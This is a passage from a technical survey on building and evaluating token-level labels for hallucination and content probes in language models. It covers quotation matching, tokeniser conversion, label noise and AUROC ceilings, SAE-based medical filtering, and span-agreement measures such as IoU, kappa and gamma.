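Tagging doesn't require an occurrence number, because the text the model has already copied shows where the tag belongs. If the copy differs slightly from the original, Semin and colleagues' program estimates the position and takes the nearest passage that matches the tagged words.

The translation scores are low for every method. The models and the human annotators evidently disagreed about which passages were errors and how serious they were, and a better way of indicating where a passage is can't fix that.

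### Forcing an exact copy

Semin and colleagues also propose a method called LogitMatch, which makes an inexact quotation impossible. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the next token is drawn according to those scores. LogitMatch blocks some of the tokens while the model is writing a quotation:

1. Outside quotations, the model writes freely.
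2. When a quotation opens, the model may choose only a token that occurs in the input text.
3. After that, it may only continue with whatever comes next in the input or close the quotation.

The tokeniser complicates the last step. The input "Hello." may consist of the tokens "Hello" and ".", but the model may start its copy with "Hel". LogitMatch therefore has to allow every token that correctly continues the text, even if the input was not split at that point. It also has to handle tokens that combine a quotation mark with a letter or a comma.

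In one example, the input contained the French place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Llama-3.3-70B quoted it as "Saint-Gaudens", which a search of the input can't find. With LogitMatch, it kept the spaces. For Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score on grammatical errors from 12.1 to 17.4, while the score on names fell from 74.1 to 73.3. The grammatical errors were in learners' texts, which contain many mistakes that a model can correct as it copies.

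LogitMatch guarantees that a quotation exists in the text, but the model can still quote the wrong passage. LogitMatch also needs access to the logits, which GPT-5-mini and many other commercial models don't provide. Studies that use such models as annotators have to repair the quotations afterwards.

### Repairing inexact quotations

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe TokenHD, a detector for errors in mathematical solutions, in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. To build it, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems and asked four other models, which they call critics, to quote every erroneous passage. They told the critics to copy the original without modification, but many of the quotations differed from it, typically in the formatting of formulas or in paragraph breaks.

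| Critic | Exact match | After restoration | Token F1 on Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.57% | 96.43% | 43.95 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.18% | 97.46% | 55.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.66% | 99.45% | 46.60 |
| o4-mini | 83.19% | 98.74% | 71.39 |
| Reported average | 64.25% | 98.10% | |

The plain mean of the four exact-match rates is 62.40%, so the reported average presumably gives more weight to critics that quoted more passages.

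The last column shows how well each critic's labels agreed with reference labels from GPT-5 and o3 on solutions that contained errors. GPT-4.1 quoted most exactly but was much worse than o4-mini at finding errors, so a team that chose its annotator by match rate would have got worse labels.

The restoration procedure works as follows:

1. Put all the quoted fragments on a list.
2. Give o4-mini the original solution and the list, and ask it to return the exact original passage for each fragment.
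3. Search the solution for each passage that o4-mini returns. Keep the passages that occur in it exactly, and put the others on a new list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new list, and stop when the list is empty or after three rounds.

Step 3 checks only that a passage exists in the solution. If o4-mini returned a different equation from the one the critic meant, the fragment would still count as restored. The 98.10% is therefore an upper limit on the share of fragments that ended up in the right place. In later rounds, o4-mini is given its own failed attempt instead of the critic's wording, so a fragment can move further from its source. TokenHD then applies the any-overlap rule and combines the critics' labels in a weighted average.

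In *PersianAnonymizer*, Shalchian, Amiri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) used string similarity instead of a second model. They had language models mark names, phone numbers and other personal details in 265,000 Persian chat messages. A program then searched the message for each marked phrase, allowing for differences in punctuation. If it found nothing, it accepted a passage with a similarity of at least 0.6. This fuzzy matching located fewer than 5% of all annotations and raised the total located to over 99%.

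A threshold of 0.6 is lenient for short strings. Shalchian and colleagues don't name their similarity measure, but a common one doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two strings. Suppose an annotator corrects "2002" to "2005" while quoting it. The two years share three characters, which gives $6/8 = 0.75$, so fuzzy matching can still find "2002" in the answer. But "2015" elsewhere in the answer also scores 0.75. The match can also cover too little text, since "Sarah" alone scores $10/15 = 0.67$ against "Sarah Chen". A program that accepted the first passage above the threshold, rather than the best one, could lose half of the name.

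TokenHD's critic models all date from 2025, and many newer models quote more exactly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to support answers to clinical questions with word-for-word quotations from medical guidelines. Exact matches ranged from 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 11 models reached at least 88%. Copying from a guideline is probably easier than copying faulty mathematics, where formulas can be written in several ways. Even so, inexact quotation may be a minor problem with a strong current model, but a small, cheap annotator can still misquote half the time.

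### Which quotations go missing

When a program discards a quotation, the quotation's tokens keep the label 0, as in the data of Obeso and colleagues. Suppose DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had found every error, all the error spans were equally long, and a study kept only the model's exact quotations. About 27% of the wrong tokens would then have the label 1. A perfect detector would flag all the wrong tokens, but its measured precision would be about 27%, because most of its correct flags would count as false positives.

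Random losses would at least leave a fair sample of errors among the positive labels. The available evidence suggests that the losses aren't random.

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) examined why quotations fail to match. Six models answered veterinary questions and supported their answers with quotations from research articles. The share of excerpts that exactly matched the cited lines ranged from 41.5% for Mistral Small 4 to 93.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. A manual check of 100 of these excerpts found that it had sorted 89 correctly.

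For most of the models, nearly all the failures were formatting differences or paraphrases. Mistral Small 4 paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts and fabricated at least part of another 14%. A better search can locate excerpts that differ only in formatting, but paraphrases need something like TokenHD's restoration. A fabricated quotation has no correct location, so any method that assigns it one adds a wrong label.

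GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with an ellipsis, and allowing for ellipses in the search raised its match rate from about 80% to 93%. A strict search probably misses long spans more often than short ones, since a model is more likely to abbreviate them. In TokenHD's data, the search is more likely to miss passages with formulas, so a detector trained only on exact matches would be trained on fewer equation errors than the critics found.

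In hallucination studies, the most worrying cause of failed matches is annotators correcting text as they copy it. An annotator that has just looked up a novelist's year of birth may write "born in 2005" when quoting "born in 2002". The search then fails because the annotator has corrected an error in the passage, so the program loses true hallucinations more often than correct entities. Studies usually report a single match rate for all quotations, so it isn't known how often this happens.

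Language can matter too. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) found that models often failed to copy Czech and Slovak evidence exactly. Llama 3.1 8B produced a high share of valid quotations, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b did poorly.

In the Persian study, about 1% of the marked phrases remained unmatched. Most of these were stray English or Chinese fragments that the annotating model had produced and that weren't in the messages, so discarding them was correct.

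A study can also discard the whole response when a quotation fails. This avoids the false 0 labels but removes the kinds of text that are hard to quote. TokenHD similarly filters out any solution with a wrong final answer and no marked error, which catches solutions where every quotation was lost. If only one of two quotations was lost, the solution normally stays in the data with one error unmarked.

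### Moving labels between tokenisers

Researchers often need labels for the same text in more than one model, for instance when one model processes text that another generated. A list of 0s and 1s made for one tokeniser doesn't fit another. Llama-2-7B splits "Wednesday" into "Wed", "nes" and "day", while Mistral-7B keeps it as a single token. If an annotator marks "Wednesday" as an error, it gives three positive tokens in Llama-2-7B and one in Mistral-7B.

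Labels have to be converted between tokenisers through character positions, and it matters which positions are used. Suppose an annotator marks only the last digit of "2002". One tokeniser splits the year into "200" and "2", so its second token is labelled 1. Another splits it into "20" and "02". If a program converts the first tokeniser's labels to the second's with the any-overlap rule, "02" is labelled 1. Converting back labels the whole year, because "02" overlaps both "200" and "2". With full containment or the majority rule, the first conversion loses the label, since only half of "02" is inside the marked text.

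Keeping the annotator's original character span and projecting it separately onto each tokeniser's tokens avoids this build-up. This isn't possible when the labels come from a model's own tokens, as with the labels that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) derives from a sparse autoencoder.

LEMON derives its token labels from character spans. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used responses from six models, three of which already had annotated responses. Qwen2.5-32B marked hallucinated passages in the responses of the other three. A program searched for each quoted passage in the response and discarded any without an exact match. It then labelled the response's tokens by the any-overlap rule, using the tokeniser of the model that wrote the response. The same rule was applied to the existing annotations, so the labels are comparable across the six models.

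To check the positions, Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the recorded text of each span in 90 of the newly annotated responses with the text at its recorded position. All 220 spans matched. This rules out a drift in the character positions, such as one caused by confusing bytes with characters. But the program had already discarded every quotation it couldn't find, and the researchers don't report how many. The check would also miss a span placed on the wrong copy of a repeated phrase, because the text is the same in both places.

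The audit did find a different conversion error. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes listed a passage as hallucinated and then retracted this in its explanation. In one case, it listed a sentence about a magazine's apology, then wrote that the source supported the sentence. The program used only the list, so it still labelled the sentence as hallucinated. Bar-Shalom and colleagues estimate that this error affected 49 of the 2,967 spans in the full test set, or 1.7%.

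## Wrong labels and what they do to results

Even when a program projects every span onto the right tokens, the labels can be wrong because the annotator may have misjudged the text. Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the correct ones. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong, but often more on whether the errors follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

### Uniform, class-dependent and text-dependent errors

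Suppose an annotator checks the names and dates in a long answer. Let $y$ be the true label of an entity (1 for hallucinated, 0 for correct) and $\tilde{y}$ the label the annotator records.

With uniform noise, every label has the same probability $\rho$ of being wrong. An annotator who hits the wrong key on 5% of entities, regardless of their type, produces this noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) calls the assumption of uniform noise restrictive, and few real annotators fit it.

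Class-dependent noise has a separate error rate for each class:

$$\rho_+ = P(\tilde{y}=0 \mid y=1), \qquad \rho_- = P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid y=0)$$

An annotator that flags every entity it can't confirm misses few hallucinations (low $\rho_+$) but flags many correct entities (high $\rho_-$). Within each class, every entity still has the same chance of a wrong label.

When noise depends on the text, the two rates become functions $\rho_+(x)$ and $\rho_-(x)$. For example, an annotator may flag a small-town mayor's correct name because a web search turns up nothing, but it is unlikely to make that mistake with a president. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats noise in this general form.

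Text-dependent noise is the hardest kind to detect because audits usually report averages. Suppose 80 of 100 correct entities are well known and the annotator never flags them, but it flags 15 of the 20 obscure ones. Its overall false positive rate is 15%, the same as if it had flagged 15 of the 100 at random. A second annotator that uses the same search engine will probably flag the same obscure names, so high agreement doesn't rule out the problem.

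Marking correct names as wrong because they are obscure is also the easiest kind of labelling error for a probe to learn. A model's activations probably reflect how obscure a name is, so a probe can lower its training loss by giving high scores to obscure names, including the correct ones. Random annotation mistakes don't correlate with anything in the activations, so a probe can fit them only by memorising examples.

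### How wrong labels change AUROC

AUROC compares random pairs of one positive and one negative case. If some labels are wrong, some of those pairs include a mislabelled case. Let $a$ be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, $b$ the share of recorded negatives that are really positive, and $A$ the true AUROC. Assume that among cases with the same true label, the detector's scores are unrelated to whether the annotator made a mistake.

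There are then four kinds of pair. The last column uses $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$.

| Recorded positive is truly | Recorded negative is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the recorded positive scores higher | Example share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ | 0.72 |
| positive | positive | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| negative | negative | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| negative | positive | $ab$ | $1-A$ | 0.02 |

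Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-a-b)A + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)(A - 0.5)$$

With a true AUROC of 0.90, the measured AUROC in the example is $0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.78$. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues prove this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), and Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive an equivalent one.

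Under the independence assumption, wrong labels shrink the gap between each detector's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor. A detector that scores higher than another on clean labels therefore also scores higher on noisy ones, apart from sampling error.

An audit usually measures $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, not $a$ and $b$. To convert them, one also needs the true base rate $\pi$. The share of cases with a recorded label of 1 is $\tilde\pi = (1-\rho_+)\pi + \rho_-(1-\pi)$, and then

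$$a = \frac{\rho_-(1-\pi)}{\tilde\pi}, \qquad b = \frac{\rho_+\,\pi}{1-\tilde\pi}$$

A perfect detector has $A = 1$, so the highest possible measured score is $1 - (a+b)/2$. The table gives this maximum for two annotators, one who gets a random 5% of all labels wrong and one who misses 20% of the true positives but never labels a negative as positive.

| True base rate | Ceiling, 5% of all labels wrong | Ceiling, 20% of positives missed |
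|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

At a base rate of 1%, the annotator with a 5% error rate wrongly flags about five negatives for every positive it correctly flags, so 84% of its recorded positives are wrong. The other annotator's misses are only a tiny share of its recorded negatives. Because most token-level behaviours are rare, false flags distort AUROC far more than misses do. Label noise also makes AUROC depend on the base rate, which it doesn't when the labels are correct.

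### When the detector and the annotator make the same mistakes

If the independence assumption fails, noisy labels can raise the measured AUROC. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 30 are invented, 60 are correct and well known, and 10 are correct but obscure. The annotator flags the 30 invented entities and the 10 obscure ones.

An ideal detector scores the invented entities 0.9 and all the others 0.1. A detector that responds to obscurity also gives 0.9 to entities that are obscure but correct.

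| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Obscurity | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The obscurity detector is worse but appears perfect because it makes the same mistakes as the annotator, so a team that used this test to choose a probe would choose the wrong one.

*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) shows how few labels it takes to produce such an effect. In one test, a router scored prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. Its scores followed the surface wording of the prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985) but their meaning only weakly (0.592). The experimenters then changed 36 of the 450 labels for meaning in the router's favour, turning low-scoring positives into negatives and high-scoring negatives into positives. This raised the AUROC for meaning from 0.592 to 0.835. When they instead added random noise at a rate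 of 20%, it fell to 0.526.

These changes are a worst case, because the experimenters chose each one to help the router. Real annotators don't see a detector's scores, but a detector trained on an annotator's labels can still adapt to that annotator.

### What the audit implies for the hallucination probes

The planted-error audit by Obeso and colleagues used 100 texts. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversational answers without changing the facts, and then a language model inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The annotator missed 175 of the 904 planted errors (19.4%) and flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

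The team writes that labelling errors set an upper limit on performance, but it doesn't calculate that limit. The formula above gives a rough estimate if the audit's error rates also hold for the real test data and the annotator's mistakes are independent of the probe's scores.

The simplest calculation sets $\rho_+$ to 19.4% and $\rho_-$ to 15.8%. If half of the entities are actually wrong, $a$ is 16.4% and $b$ is 18.7%, so a perfect detector would score 0.82. No other base rate gives a noticeably higher ceiling. Yet the linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.87, and the probe with LoRA adapters scored 0.90.

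Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the calculation treats the misses. Whenever the annotator listed an entity that overlapped a planted error, it gave the right verdict, all 729 times. The other 175 errors were apparently in entities that it never listed. The AUROC test scores only listed entities, so these misses would be absent from it and $b$ could be close to 0. That leaves only the false flags:

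| Share of entities truly wrong | Ceiling with misses and false flags | Ceiling with false flags only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.93 |

On this more generous calculation, 0.87 is possible if at least 30% of the listed entities are truly wrong, and 0.90 if at least 40% are. Both cases require a perfect detector, which a linear probe is unlikely to be. The required shares also look high. In Prasad and colleagues' data, 34.5% of entities would count as hallucinated under the same rule. If the recorded share here were similar and 15.8% of the correct entities had false flags, only about 22% would truly be wrong, and the ceiling would again be 0.82. So at least one of the two assumptions is probably false.

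The audit may not represent the real data. Planted errors are subtle changes to true passages, while a model's own inventions may be easier to recognise, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. The rewriting step could also have introduced real mistakes that the annotator was right to flag, though the team saw no sign of this. In either case, the real labels would be more accurate than the audit suggests. The team expects them to be less accurate, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most of what a model writes. The human check also suggests this, with disagreement on 16% of 50 listed entities.

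The probe may instead share the annotator's mistakes. The annotator was told to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure details and to answer "Insufficient Information", which counts as hallucinated, if it couldn't confirm them. Correct but obscure entities are therefore likely to be wrongly labelled as hallucinated, and a language model is also likely to be unsure about them.

Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the Llama-3.1-8B test answers that Sonnet had labelled. With the new labels, the AUROC of the probe on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.910 to 0.923, and that of the probe on Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.933 to 0.941. This is some evidence that the probes hadn't mostly learned quirks peculiar to Sonnet, which should have lowered the scores. However, the two Claude models could share a tendency to flag obscure facts, so the comparison can't rule out mistakes common to both.

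The results on mathematics are stronger evidence that the probes detect real errors. Solutions are graded by their final answer, without a web search, and the linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.86. This doesn't show how much of the 0.87 on long answers comes from shared mistakes. To find out, someone would have to recheck flagged entities with high and low probe scores separately. If the false flags were concentrated among the high scores, the measured AUROC would be too high.

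Shared mistakes would also bias the comparison with other methods. Semantic entropy, which reached 0.71, was not trained on the annotator's labels, so it could not learn the annotator's labelling patterns. The gap of 0.16 is probably too large for this bias alone to explain.

### Labels made from SAE features

Human or model annotators are too expensive for some uses of token labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford wanted to train language models that know little medicine, so they had to find the medical tokens in an entire training corpus. They labelled a sample using features from a sparse autoencoder, then trained a classifier that needs little compute to label the rest.

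They took an existing SAE for the model Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, they had 600 medical features. They labelled tokens in two steps:

1. A token is medical if its activation is at least four standard deviations above the mean on at least two of the 600 features.
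2. A token next to a medical token is also medical if at least one of the features is active on it. This step repeats until no more labels change.

In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" might pass the threshold in step 1. If a medical feature is weakly active on "the", step 2 adds that token, and the next round may add "insert". The rule requires two features in step 1 because one alone is unreliable. Some features cover health in general and are also active on biochemistry, which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep.

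A wrong description adds text-dependent noise, because it mislabels every token on which the feature is active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description referred to names of researchers and scientific authors. Discarding poorly fitting descriptions and requiring two features reduce this risk. Rathi and Radford chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the results and describe the remaining noise as systematic.

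They planned to train models with a different tokeniser from Gemma's, so they converted the labels with the any-overlap rule from the previous section, which can only widen the passages labelled medical.

The final classifier was a linear probe on a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It learned from 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents. ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model, reached 0.812. Both figures measure agreement with the SAE labels, not with a human judgement of what is medical, so the classifier's F1 would fall if it corrected a mistake in those labels.

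The models trained on the filtered text give better evidence that the labels caught most of the tokens that mattered. For the largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford replaced every token labelled medical with a placeholder. Its loss on medical text was as high as that of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole medical documents instead gave a factor of only about 30. This measure isn't fully independent of the labels, because the SAE labelling was also used to remove unrelated tokens from the test text. But the token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams, while its performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

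### Why small errors can hurt and rough labels can suffice

In the same work, random label errors made filtering much worse, yet classifiers trained on very rough labels did almost as well as those trained on fine ones.

For the first result, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share $r$ of the classifier's decisions before filtering. The classifier agreed with 89% of the SAE labels, so the error rate after flipping was

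$$1 - 0.89(1-r) - 0.11r$$

Flipping 10% of the labelling decisions raised the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. Models of up to 521 million parameters were trained at each level of noise. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million medical tokens and a classifier catches 90 million of them, leaving 10 million in the training data. Flipping 5% of its decisions at random puts 4.5 million of the caught tokens back and removes 0.5 million of the missed ones. The training data then contains 14 million medical tokens, 40% more than before. The returned tokens are a random sample of everything the classifier had caught, including the most plainly medical passages.

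For the other result, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token took the label of the document or sentence containing it. Document labels are very rough at the token level. In documents that a classifier identified as medical, the SAE method marked only half of the tokens as medical. Even so, probes trained on document or sentence labels were only slightly worse when tested on the SAE token labels. They were also marginally worse as filters, and this gap widened as the language models grew.

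The noise enters at different points in these experiments. Suppose "catheter" occurs 1,000 times and 10% of its labels are wrong. If those are training labels, the probe learns that tokens like this are medical about 90% of the time, so it flags all 1,000. If the errors are in the filter's decisions, 100 occurrences stay in the corpus. Training can average out random label errors, but no later step corrects the filter's errors.

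The errors from copying document labels to tokens partly average out in the same way. The word "the" occurs in medical and non-medical documents alike, so the share of its occurrences labelled 1 is about the share of documents that are medical, whereas nearly every "catheter" is labelled 1. The probe can therefore rank "catheter" above "the", even though many of its training labels were wrong. The errors do not average out for words that regularly accompany medical content without being medical, such as "participants" in reports of clinical trials.

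Averaging does not reduce the effect of errors in test labels. If half of the recorded positives are wrong, $a$ is 0.5, and under independence even a perfect token detector will have a measured AUROC no higher than 0.75. Document labels that are adequate for training a probe may therefore be useless for testing it.

Rathi and Radford also tried weak labels. They trained a classifier on a 13-million-parameter model, used it to label new text, and then used those labels to train a probe on a 224-million-parameter model. The probe did better than the classifier at the token level but always did worse at the document level. A likely reason is that a document yields thousands of token labels but only one document label, which leaves fewer labels to average over.

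The paper also argues that a poor classifier can still filter well if it flags tokens aggressively and the language model is large enough to learn from what remains. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment changed only the threshold of the paper's best classifier. When classifiers of different quality each removed exactly 20% of tokens, the better classifiers filtered better.

Rough labels probably work better for medicine than for hallucination, because medical text has its own vocabulary and hallucinated text doesn't. The token "2002" can be correct in one biography and wrong in another, so a probe trained on answer-level labels would have to find the difference in the activations around it.

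### Copied labels without a helpful vocabulary

Sentence difficulty also isn't tied to particular words. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained classifiers to recognise sentences too complex for Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. They paired Vikidia articles with Wikipedia articles on the same topics, then labelled every Wikipedia sentence "complex" and every Vikidia sentence "simple". Wikipedia contains plenty of simple sentences, so many of the "complex" labels are wrong. They compared several methods for finding and removing suspicious training sentences, and tested the results on sentences they had cleaned by hand.

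In English, cleaning raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.92. In French, which had more than five times as many sentences, the AUROC was already 0.92 without cleaning, and the best method raised it to 0.94. Label noise seems to have done more harm in English because the dataset was smaller.

The details make that doubtful. One method reached 0.92 in English by removing 3,037 sentences, or 0.84% of the data, and a combination of two methods reached the same score by removing only 476. If document labels were wrong for a large share of sentences, nearly all the wrong labels remained after cleaning. The classifier trained on uncleaned French data also scored 0.85 on the English test, far above the classifier trained on uncleaned English. The English baseline may have failed to train, perhaps because its training data had about 15 complex sentences for every simple one. The French results are a better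 guide to the effect of the labels, and cleaning made little difference in French.

Cleaning can also make results worse. Co-teaching, in which two models choose low-loss examples for each other, marked a third of the French sentences as noisy, and the AUROC fell to 0.54. Wrong labels often have high loss, but so do correct labels on difficult or unusual sentences.

### Probes and fine-tuned models trained on wrong labels

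Menon and colleagues show that under uniform or class-dependent noise, the probability of a recorded 1 increases with the probability of a true 1. A sufficiently flexible classifier that learns the noisy probabilities therefore still ranks cases correctly. However, their bound on its error grows by a factor of $1/(1-a-b)$. For balanced classes with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, the factor is 1.7, 2.5 and 5.

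A linear probe has limited flexibility, so the best probe for noisy labels may differ from the best one for clean labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that this can happen with the usual cross-entropy loss because noise adds terms that don't cancel. The terms do cancel for a symmetric loss, where the penalties for a score and its negative always add up to the same constant. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better on noisy labels than many standard losses.

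*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures how flipping a random share of the training labels affects the accuracy of three models fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
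| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Accuracy fell slightly with 20% of labels flipped and severely with 40%, roughly as expected from the growing factor. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with clean ones, so individual figures in the table aren't very reliable. Spelling mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point.

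Randomly flipping labels probably makes models look more robust to label noise than they are. The same work cites a 2022 finding by Zhu and colleagues that the language model BERT withstands artificial label noise but performs substantially worse with realistic, text-dependent noise.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested two probes on Gemma-2-9B across 113 classification datasets, flipping between 0% and 50% of the training labels and keeping the test labels clean. One probe was ordinary logistic regression on the activations, and the other used only the 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. On average, the SAE probe did no better than logistic regression at any level of noise, even though its fewer and more meaningful inputs should have made it less likely to fit random errors.

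Researchers sometimes check probes by shuffling all the labels, which is the extreme case of random noise. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. Their AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.49 with shuffled ones. The experimenters conclude that the probes detect correctness and not some accidental structure. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a probe that had learned an annotator's systematic mistakes would also fall to chance with shuffled labels. At the best layer for each model and style of text, shuffled labels gave AUROCs of up to 0.62, so a study that tries many layers and reports the best one needs to compare it with a baseline higher than 0.5.

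Kantamneni and colleagues also found errors already present in the labels of CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences that activated it were labelled "grammatical". Most of these sentences looked ungrammatical to the researchers too. They had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them.

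They then trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Overall accuracy was about the same for all. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, however, the single feature did best, followed by the 128-feature probe, and logistic regression was clearly worst. Logistic regression had apparently learned to reproduce more of the dataset's mistakes. Since overall accuracy was similar, the single feature must have done worse on sentences with correct labels, so a simpler classifier isn't necessarily better.

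The 25% figure depends on treating the three models as right. When native speakers checked the labels for the CoLA paper, they disagreed with only 13%. Some of the supposed errors are probably sentences on which competent speakers disagree.

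## When annotators disagree

Two annotators can label the same sentence differently without either making a mistake. If one overlooks a wrong date and changes the label after seeing the evidence, the original label was an error. If both have the same evidence and instructions and still differ, the question may have more than one defensible answer. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from noise, and also from difficulty, because a hard question can have a single right answer. A dataset normally records all of these cases the same way, as a 1 from one annotator and a 0 from the other.

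### Whether, where and what kind

Annotators may disagree on whether anything is wrong with a text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a product text that lists four sensors in a tone suggesting that the device has many more, when it has only those four. Every stated fact is true, so one annotator may leave the sentence unmarked while another marks it as misleading.

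Annotators may also agree that there is an error but disagree about where it ends. Suppose a solution contains "7 × 8 = 54, and 54 + 10 = 64". The addition is valid, but its result is wrong because 54 is wrong. In their rubric for such solutions, Min and colleagues tell human annotators to mark both an error and any further error it causes. A later rule is to leave a step unmarked if it only inherits an earlier mistake. The later rules are meant for ambiguous cases, so presumably "64" should stay unmarked, but a careful annotator could follow either rule. The prompt for the critic models, which label the training data, has no rule on this.

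Disagreement about categories can change the token labels, depending on the counting rule. Suppose a biography mentions a prize that no search result confirms, and one annotator chooses "Not Supported" while another chooses "Insufficient Information". The rule used by Obeso and colleagues gives the tokens a 1 for either verdict, but the rule used by Prasad and colleagues gives them a 1 for "Not Supported" and a 0 for "Insufficient Information".

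### Measuring agreement on spans

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "She was born in 2002 and studied in Paris," and both the year and the city are wrong. Kasner and colleagues ask annotators to mark the longest continuous span, meaning the whole fact, while Min and colleagues ask in their rubric for the shortest span that contains the error. An annotator who finds both errors and follows the first instruction might mark "born in 2002" and "studied in Paris", which is 28 characters. Another who finds the same errors but follows the second might mark only "2002" and "Paris", which is 9.

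Two common measures compare the sets of marked characters, $A$ and $B$. Intersection over union (IoU) is the share of all marked characters that both annotators marked, and character-overlap F1 compares the shared characters with the average size of the two sets:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The example gives an IoU of $9/28 = 0.32$ and an F1 of $18/37 = 0.49$, even though the annotators agree on every error.

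Neither measure allows for agreement by luck. Chance-corrected coefficients do, and the best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of characters on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had marked the same number of characters at random. The annotators agree on 23 of the sentence's 42 characters (9 marked and 14 unmarked). They would be expected to agree on 17 by chance, so kappa is $6/25 = 0.24$. The next table repeats the calculation with the same sentence as part of a 1,000-character answer with no other marks.

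| Measure | Sentence alone | Within a 1,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by both | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Kappa doubles even though the annotators did nothing differently, because correct text that nobody marked counts as agreement. Kasner and colleagues reject kappa for spans for a related reason. It needs a fixed set of units, but annotators choose how many spans to mark and where.

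They use a coefficient called gamma instead. It pairs up the two annotators' spans in the best possible way and measures how much the pairs differ in position and category. The result is called the disorder, and

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disorder}}{\text{disorder expected by chance}}$$

Gamma is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It also gives some credit for spans that are close but don't overlap. It is undefined when either annotator marks nothing, so Kasner and colleagues score those texts separately as $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the number of spans the other annotator marked. A text scores 1 if neither annotator marked anything, and 0.5 if one marked nothing and the other marked one span.

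Separating the kinds of disagreement takes more than one number. A study can report how many errors both annotators found, then how much their annotations overlap on those errors, then how often the categories match. Kasner and colleagues do part of this by calculating F1 twice, with and without requiring categories to match.

### Language models and people on the same texts

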